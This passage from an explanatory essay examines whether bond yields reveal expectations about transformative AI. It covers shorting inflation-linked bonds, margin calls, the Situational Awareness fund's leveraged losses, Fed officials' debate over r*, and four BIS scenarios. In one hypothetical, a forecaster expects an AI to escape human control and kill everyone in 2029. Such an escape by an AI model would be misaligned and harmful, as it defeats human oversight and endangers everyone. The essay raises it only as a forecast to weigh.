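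1. When yields rise by one percentage point, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its *duration*, a measure of how long its owner waits for the payments. For privately held US Treasuries, the average was about four years.
2. A three-point rise, which is what Cotra's timelines implied in their model, would therefore lower the value of those bonds by about 12%.
3. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, so they would lose about $2 trillion.
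4. Bonds with more than ten years left account for 55% of that loss. Chow and colleagues counted only these and rounded down to $1 trillion.

This is the amount bondholders would lose. No single trader could earn all of it, because selling enough bonds to earn a large share would push yields up and end the opportunity. Chow and colleagues also pointed out that philanthropists with short timelines could borrow at the low rates of the time and spend the money immediately, for example on AI safety.

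### Betting that rates will rise

A trader who expects bond prices to fall can *short sell* a bond, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later to return to its owner. Suppose an inflation-linked bond makes a single payment of $100 in twenty years and yields 2.5%. With continuous compounding, it costs $60.65. The trader sells the borrowed bond and invests the proceeds, which also earn 2.5% above inflation and grow to $65.38 in three years.

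By then the bond has seventeen years left. If its yield has risen to 5%, it costs $42.74 and the trader makes $22.64, about 37% of the sum shorted. If the yield is still 2.5%, the bond costs $65.38 and the trader breaks even, or loses a little after paying a fee to borrow the bond.

| Yield after three years | Cost of buying the bond back | Profit or loss, as a share of the sum shorted |
|---|---|---|
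| 5% | $42.74 | +37% |
| 3.5% | $55.16 | +17% |
| 2.5% | $65.38 | 0% |
| 1.5% | $77.49 | −20% |
| 0% | $100.00 | −57% |

Other investors would have to assign at least a 35% chance to explosive growth or extinction within the bond's remaining seventeen years for AI alone to push the yield to 5%. A smaller change in their beliefs would earn the trader less.

The trader also has to keep the trade open for the three years. A broker will want collateral, say $15 of the trader's own money. If the yield drops to 1.5% in the first few weeks, the bond's price rises to about $74 and the trader loses nearly all of the collateral. The broker then makes a *margin call*, a demand for more collateral. If the trader can't pay, the broker closes the trade, and the trader gains nothing from a later rise to 5%. Such a drop could easily happen, since the ten-year TIPS yield fell by about a percentage point between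 January and August 2020.

Chow and colleagues gave the example of a fund that uses borrowed money to triple a bet against long-term Treasuries, which they estimated would gain 162% if interest rates rose by three percentage points. In the online discussion of the post, one reader objected that 162% over ten years is only about 10% a year, no better than shares had done. The fund had also lost about 85% over the previous decade. If a 162% gain and an 80% loss were equally likely, the average gain would be 41% over ten years, or 3.5% a year. Another reader replied that rates might jump within a year, which would make the return far more attractive.

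### Right about AI, wrong about rates

Somebody could forecast AI perfectly and still lose money on this trade. In Maresca's second model, growth reaches 11% while the safe rate falls almost to zero, and the bottom row of the table shows the loss that would result. Yields also fell around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, so a trader who correctly expected each release to be impressive and shorted bonds around it would have lost money on average. Other investors might change their minds about AI and buy more bonds as a result, as in PIMCO's argument about anxious savers.

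Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that economists can rarely predict how a strange event will affect interest rates. Some people who saw the Covid pandemic coming made large profits by betting that share prices would become more volatile, but Yudkowsky didn't think anybody had foreseen the whole sequence of a crash, a steep recovery and then high inflation. Real yields first fell and later rose well above where they had started.

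A trader can also be right about rates for reasons unrelated to AI. The rise in real yields since January 2023 would have reduced the value of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 35% after inflation, so the trade Chow and colleagues described has worked rather well. But Christensen and Rudebusch found that real yields fell around AI releases and rose mostly on other days, so the trade's success is poor evidence that investors came to expect short timelines.

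### Does the profit come too late?

The main objection to the 2023 argument is that the bet pays off when money no longer matters. If transformative AI arrives, the successful trader is either dead or so rich that the winnings are trivial. Someone who expects it soon should therefore spend more now instead of trading. But a small minority of believers can't move interest rates by spending. The world saves very roughly $30 trillion a year. If a million believers each spent an extra $20,000, saving would fall by less than 0.1%. Rates could stay low until tens of millions of ordinary savers agreed with them.

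An asset that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives would give its final owner nothing useful, so nobody who understands this should buy it the day before. Nobody should buy it the day before that either, except in the hope of selling it to a more foolish buyer.

A bet against bonds is different because it pays off when other investors change their minds and yields rise, which could happen years before the technology arrives, while money is still useful. Halperin and colleagues replied that the objection "proves too much", because every bet against a wrong price depends on other people changing their minds later. They also didn't believe that investors had overlooked AI. The asset manager Cathie Wood expected AGI within 6 to 12 years, and Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

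Yudkowsky answered that most bets end with an event everybody can see, such as a company reporting its profits, after which the price adjusts and whoever guessed right gets paid. If AI kills everyone, there is no such moment. He also thought it very unlikely that the whole world would agree on the danger two to four years in advance. On this view, low interest rates show only that traders don't expect most other investors to be convinced in the next few years.

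The reply is stronger if AI changes things gradually. If growth climbs to 5% and then 10% over several years, investors can see it happening, and yields have time to rise. But if an intelligence explosion takes the world from ordinary growth to extinction or abundance within months, other investors may notice too late.

Suppose a trader thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving soon. If it does, there's a 50% chance that other investors notice in time, which earns the trader 37%. If they don't, the profit is worthless and counts as zero. If AI doesn't arrive, the trade loses 5% on average. The expected gain is ¼ × 37% − ½ × 5%, or about 7% of the sum shorted. The objection therefore doesn't make the trade hopeless, but 7% over three years is a modest reward for risking a loss of 20% or more, so few traders would make it their main bet.

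### Who would correct the price?

Even a good trade needs someone with enough money and patience to make it. One participant in the 2023 discussion, who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund, confirmed that nobody in those markets was talking about AI causing a huge rise in growth. The trader added that bond prices don't reflect even fully known events more than a year or two ahead, because a pandemic or a war could ruin a longer bet before it paid off. The Federal Reserve might also cut rates and buy bonds if a speculative rise in yields threatened the economy.

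The largest holders of long bonds have little reason to act either. Pension funds hold them to pay pensions, and a manager who decided that the fund wouldn't need any money after 2045 would be in trouble with regulators. A reader of the appendix on share prices by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noticed that the finance industry pays people to pick assets that beat other assets, but not to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that they can tell clients to spend their savings.

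Halperin and colleagues' best answer is that prices don't depend on a majority. The best-informed traders have the most to gain, so they trade the most, and the Treasury market is among the easiest in the world to trade in. But a small group can be right for years without having enough money to set the price. Some traders foresaw the 2008 financial crisis and made fortunes without moving the broader market much beforehand. Traders who expect AGI soon can also buy shares in AI companies instead of shorting bonds. One participant in the discussion said that they and most other believers were doing this because it paid better. Bond prices may therefore be among the last that these traders correct.

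### A fund built on short timelines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debate with Halperin inspired the bond argument, bet on AI companies. He turned an essay about the future of AI into a $1.5 billion hedge fund called Situational Awareness (Goldman, 2025). By July 2026 the fund had $45 billion in capital (Fortune, 2026). It had reportedly borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital to buy shares in companies such as SK Hynix, which makes memory chips, and CoreWeave, which runs data centres.

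A fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own loses everything if its holdings fall by 25%. If it borrows four, a 20% fall is enough. That July, investors began to worry that spending on AI infrastructure had no clear returns, and leading memory-chip shares fell by about 30%. The fund faced a "barrage of margin calls" (Fortune, August 2026), and Ken Griffin's firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares.

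Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September. Given its 65% loss in the third quarter, it must have grown more than fivefold in the first half. Investors who backed the same forecast therefore had very different returns depending on when they invested. Those who invested in January had nearly doubled their money by the end of September, while those who invested at the start of July had lost almost two-thirds of it.

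The July crash wasn't evidence against short timelines, and AI progress was about to accelerate. But the fund had to sell when its lenders wanted cash, at prices it presumably thought were too low. Forced sales push prices further from what believers in short timelines think they should be. Anyone who took the fall in AI shares as a sign that timelines had changed would have been misled, since one of the keenest believers was among the sellers.

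Aschenbrenner hasn't changed his mind. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* says his fund bought AI shares and options again before prices fell a second time. In his letter to investors, he forecasts "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). After July he promised investors he would be more careful about catastrophic losses, but Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that he is exploring a return to trading with borrowed money.

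### Saving, borrowing and betting

For most people with short timelines, who don't run hedge funds, the practical question is how much to save. In the simple theory they should save less, but in the race for capital that Maresca modelled, they save more. Two people with the same timeline could sensibly make opposite choices about saving if they disagree about whether property will still matter after advanced AI arrives.

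Borrowing avoids the problem of late profits, because the borrower gets the money first. A philanthropist who borrowed $1 million for thirty years at 1.6% above inflation, the US government's rate at the end of 2022, would eventually owe about $1.6 million in today's money. If a grant does as much good now as the same real amount would later, the loan is worthwhile when there is less than a 62% chance of having to repay it in a world where money still matters. At the December 2026 rate of 3.28%, the debt grows to $2.7 million and the threshold falls to 37%. The argument for borrowing is therefore considerably weaker than it was in 2022, and charities would also pay a higher rate than the government.

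It's also hard to find such a loan. Without collateral, lenders won't give people money to spend or donate and then wait fifteen years for most of the repayment. Mortgages and some student loans come closest, but the money has to go toward a house or a degree. When somebody asked Yudkowsky whether people worried about AI should borrow to pay for safety work, he said they should wait until timelines were even more obviously short and long-term loans were available, and then borrow only if there was something useful to do with the money.

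Some believers have made their bets public. Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano had written about being short thirty-year government bonds, although they weren't sure in 2023 whether he still was. In 2017, Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it hadn't. Ignoring interest, the terms favour Yudkowsky if the chance of extinction by then is above 50%. Yudkowsky gets his money before the world ends, but Caplan has to trust him to repay it, which would be harder if the debt were $200 million.

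Bets on growth are easier to settle. The bet on 15% growth in US output per person, described earlier, would pay out while people still use money. With θ = 1, someone who has become 15% richer values an extra dollar only 13% less, so the winnings would still be worth something to them.

### Beliefs that are wrong and beliefs that can't be traded on

A forecast can be correct even if nobody can make money from it. A wrong forecast can also be impossible to trade on, and then the market can't show that it is wrong. Prices are evidence about a forecast only if they would differ depending on whether it is true.

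Suppose Carla expects growth to rise visibly, passing 10% by 2030 and continuing to climb. David expects nothing unusual until 2029, when an AI escapes human control and kills everyone within weeks. If Carla is right, betting on higher interest rates should pay well, so she needs to explain why so few investors are doing it. David's forecast implies much the same rates until 2029 as a forecast that nothing unusual will ever happen. Ordinary rates are therefore little evidence against his forecast, but they don't support it either, so he has to argue for it from what AI systems can do.

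Many forecasters take both possibilities seriously. Suppose one of them gives Carla's forecast a 30% chance and David's 10%, and thinks ordinary rates are 20% likely if Carla is right and 80% likely otherwise. After seeing ordinary rates, this forecaster should lower Carla's chance to about 10% and raise David's to about 13%. The total chance that either is right falls from 40% to 23%, and more than half of that is the chance of David's forecast, in which investors could not have profited from predicting AI.

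## What do central bankers conclude for interest rates?

Central bankers have to set interest rates while forecasters still disagree about AI. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee votes eight times a year, and its members disagree about whether AI is a reason to raise rates or cut them.

Central bankers vote on the *policy rate*, the short-term interest rate that a central bank controls. In the United States, this is the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Revell (2026), in *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*, reports that the Fed raised it in September because inflation was well above the 2% target. Gioino (2026), in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*, reports that the Fed's rate-setting committee voted 10–2 in October to keep it between 3.75% and 4%, and that traders were betting on another rise in December.

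Central bankers have to estimate r*, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had faded, to judge whether their policy rate is pushing inflation up or down. Suppose the policy rate is 4% and people expect inflation of 3%, so the real policy rate is 1%. If r* is 0.5%, borrowing is slightly expensive and inflation should fall. If AI has raised r* to 2%, the same policy rate makes borrowing cheap and inflation should rise.

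The economist John Taylor proposed a rule of thumb in 1993 that shows how the pieces fit together:

policy rate = r* + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2%) + ½ × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. The Fed doesn't follow this rule mechanically, but the rule helps explain the disagreement. If AI raises r* by half a percentage point, the rule gives a policy rate half a point higher. If AI lowers inflation by half a point, the rule gives a rate 0.75 points lower.

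### Barr's case against lower rates

In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) accepts that a lasting rise in productivity growth would let wages and output grow faster without adding to inflation. But he expects it to raise r*, through the extra investment and lower saving described earlier, and he modestly raised his own estimate of r* in 2025. He also thinks AI could add to inflation in the short term, for example if data centres need more electricity than the grid can deliver. He concludes that the AI boom is "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

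Several colleagues agree with at least part of this. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November that permanently faster productivity growth might make companies want to invest more, "raising the level of interest rates". Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, said in February that AI investment may already be driving up the neutral rate (another name for r*), according to Yardeni Research (2026).

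Barr's argument about saving depends on workers expecting to gain from AI. He also describes a "jobless boom", in which AI agents and robots replace so many people that a large share of the population can't find work. Workers who expected this would have good reason to save more, as they do in Maresca's second model, and r* might fall. Barr's view of r* therefore fits best with gradual adoption. In February, he thought the evidence favoured that scenario.

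Even gradual adoption of AI might not raise r*. Barr points out in a note that the benefits of earlier inventions are fading, so the economy may need AI just to keep productivity growing at its usual rate. Christensen and Rudebusch also found that estimates of r* fell around AI releases, which does not support his argument for a higher r*, though their method would miss a slow change in beliefs.

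### Warsh's case for lower rates

Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in 2026, has emphasised AI's effect on supply. In a November 2025 article quoted by the Stanford Review, he called AI "a significant disinflationary force". Stephen Miran, who joined the Fed's board in 2025, has likewise argued that AI expands what the economy can supply and so leaves room for lower rates.

AI could lower inflation by slowing the rise in labour costs. If wages rise by 4% a year and each worker produces 2% more, the labour cost of each product rises by 2%. If AI raises productivity growth to 3%, that cost rises by only 1%. If inflation fell by one percentage point as a result, the Taylor rule would lower the policy rate by 1.5 points. But if workers then win raises of 5%, the labour cost of each product rises by 2% again. In this example, AI lowers inflation only until wage growth has risen by as much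 as productivity growth.

The Stanford Review adds that Warsh thinks rate cuts should come before the productivity gains. This is the most controversial part of his view. Kedia (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, warns that it could lead to premature cuts. Warsh thinks most of the gains lie ahead. In July, The Pulse of NH's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely ‘big winner’ in AI race* (2026) quoted him saying the AI revolution was in its "first or second inning".

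Since becoming chair, Warsh has grown more cautious in public. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that in a speech on 16 November Warsh spent more time on the risks of AI than before. He didn't mention inflation or say what the Fed should do next. Several of his colleagues had said the previous week that building data centres was pushing up the prices of chips, electricity and copper. Smartphone prices had just risen at the fastest pace on record.

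### Which comes first, the spending or the gains?

Part of this disagreement is about timing. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, warned in May 2026 that people and companies may spend in anticipation of AI's gains, which would raise inflation. For example, a household that expects to be richer in 2030 can renovate its kitchen now, which adds to demand for builders before AI can add to the supply.

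Everyone could be right about a different stage. The numbers below are invented, and the last column applies Taylor's rule.

| Stage | r* | Inflation | Output gap | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| People spend before the gains arrive | 1% | 3% | +1% | 5% |
| Supply grows faster than spending | 1% | 1.5% | −1% | 1.75% |
| Spending catches up and growth stays higher | 2% | 2% | 0% | 4% |

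Goolsbee warns about the stage in the second row, Warsh hopes for the third, and Barr's estimate of r* concerns the fourth. The third stage might never happen if people spend the gains as fast as they arrive. It is most likely if the gains surprise people, because nobody will have spent them in advance.

Goolsbee's argument implies that the more people believe AI will soon make them rich, the stronger the case for raising rates now, whether or not they are right. If they turn out to be wrong, spending will fall and the Fed will probably have to cut.

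So far there is more evidence of AI spending than of productivity gains. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, said in a speech in May that it would be "risky" to rely on future productivity growth to solve today's inflation problem (Axios, *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*, 2026). He added that he would change his position if productivity growth were clearly bringing inflation down to target (St. Louis Fed, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*). That condition is fair, but it hasn't been met yet. In *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, Levin (2026) similarly calls Warsh's view a long-run bet at a time when AI is adding to inflation.

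But Warsh could still be right about AI even though inflation is high. Energy prices also rose sharply after the conflict in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and AI may be holding down some other prices. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that AI affects demand and supply at once, which makes the usual economic signals harder to interpret. For example, growth of 4% might mean that the economy is overheating or that it can now produce more.

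### Four futures from the Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is owned by central banks and does research for them. Its *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of its annual economic report, simulates four futures in a model where AI can take over a growing share of tasks. The model has two kinds of households, workers and owners of capital, and workers spend more of each extra dollar than owners do.

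| Future | Growth | Labour's share of income | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Falls less than with a demand bottleneck, if at all | Stays at its level before AI |
| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed amount | Falls less than with a demand bottleneck, if at all | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2% | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then drops below its level before AI |
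| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |

BIS presents most of the results as charts and states only one growth rate, the 2% baseline. The scale ends at 2% on the chart of r* in 2040 and at 5% on the chart of growth up to 2060.

The *demand bottleneck* is the least familiar of the four. Most growth models assume that somebody buys whatever the economy can produce. In this one, automation moves income from workers to owners, who spend less of it. Companies expect a smaller market, so they stop paying to automate more tasks, even though the technology would let them.

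Suppose a company could develop an AI service for $8 million. It expects sales of $100 million and keeps 10% as profit, so it would earn $10 million and the service is worth developing. Workers in this economy receive 60% of all income and spend 90 cents of each dollar, while owners receive the rest and spend 40 cents. Together they spend 70% of income. If automation elsewhere cuts the workers' share to 30%, total spending drops to 55% of income. If the company's sales shrink in proportion, they fall to about $79 million and its profit to $7.9 million, which is less than the $8 million development cost, so it cancels the project.

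Three things could prevent the bottleneck in this example. The example holds total income constant, but if automation had raised it by more than 27%, people would be spending more than before despite their lower spending rate, and the company would go ahead with the project. Governments could also tax the owners and give the money to workers. And when owners save more, interest rates fall, which makes projects like this one cheaper to finance.

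The central bank is partly responsible for that last remedy, but it can't cut its policy rate far below zero. BIS cites a 2026 paper by Fornaro and Wolf in which automation reduces demand so much that the central bank can't cut rates far enough to revive spending, a situation called a *liquidity trap*.

The bottleneck is another way for AI to take over a great deal of work while long-term rates stay low, which complicates inferring timelines from bond yields. Rates are low in Maresca's second model because frightened workers buy bonds, whereas with the bottleneck they are low because companies see too few customers to justify investing. Rates still rise at first with the bottleneck, so an investor who expected this future would probably want a higher rate on a five-year bond than on a thirty-year one.

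According to BIS, which scenario occurs depends on how much AI profits rely on consumer spending, how quickly competition reduces those profits and how fast AI products become obsolete. Nobody knows these numbers yet. BIS recommends policies that would work reasonably well in many scenarios, which is sensible but not specific enough for the Fed to decide what to do in December.

### Officials' scenarios and short timelines

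Warsh has described three scenarios of his own. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) summarises the first two. In the best one, workers and owners share the gains, growth stays above its long-run average and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In the second, growth is also above average, but automation raises unemployment. In the third, AI investments disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows.

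The third case calls for rate cuts, the normal response to a slump. The second is harder because, Barr says, monetary policy can't fix unemployment caused by a lasting change in the kinds of workers companies need, and officials may struggle to recognise such a change while it is happening. If a slump raises unemployment from 4% to 6%, cheaper borrowing can help people get their jobs back, but if the same rise happens because AI has replaced call-centre workers, rate cuts may mostly raise inflation.

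Warsh calls AI "SI", short for super intelligence, because President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term. The term can make his scenarios sound far more extreme than they are. In his 2025 article, Warsh wrote that an extra percentage point of productivity growth would double living standards within a generation. Growth of 3% a year doubles incomes in about 23 years, but growth of 2% would raise them by nearly 60% over the same period. People with short timelines think incomes could double in less than three years.

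The BIS chart suggests similarly modest expectations. Under the Ramsey rule with the values used earlier, growth of 30% a year implies a real rate of about 31%. BIS expects r* to be no higher than about 2% in 2040 even with transformative AI, so it must be assuming either much slower growth or an acceleration that mostly comes after 2040. None of these officials' scenarios includes human extinction. Warsh comes closest when he mentions the danger of "bad actors" attacking critical infrastructure.

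Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, quotes Warsh's warning that the staff's contingencies are "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts", and that the most accurate one is probably not among them. Officials also have less need than bond investors to predict conditions in 2040, because the Fed can change its rate at the next meeting, while someone who buys a thirty-year bond commits to one yield. An official could privately expect explosive growth in 2032 and still vote for a 4% rate today.

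This flexibility helps less if AI improves very suddenly. If r* rose by ten points within a few months, a policy rate of 4% would make borrowing very cheap. The Fed would then have to raise the rate about as fast as it did in the second half of 1980 or accept much higher inflation.

Some central bankers are taking more extreme possibilities seriously. The Bank of England held a conference in June on transformative AI and monetary policy, where Lukasz Rachel presented *What next for r*?* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) names three outside leaders for its AI task force: the investor Marc Andreessen, Microsoft's Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, whose model with Tonetti allows for infinite income before 2060. Jones is on leave from Stanford at Anthropic. All three know the technology well, but they also have an interest in what the Fed concludes about it, because they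 work for companies that sell AI or invest in it.
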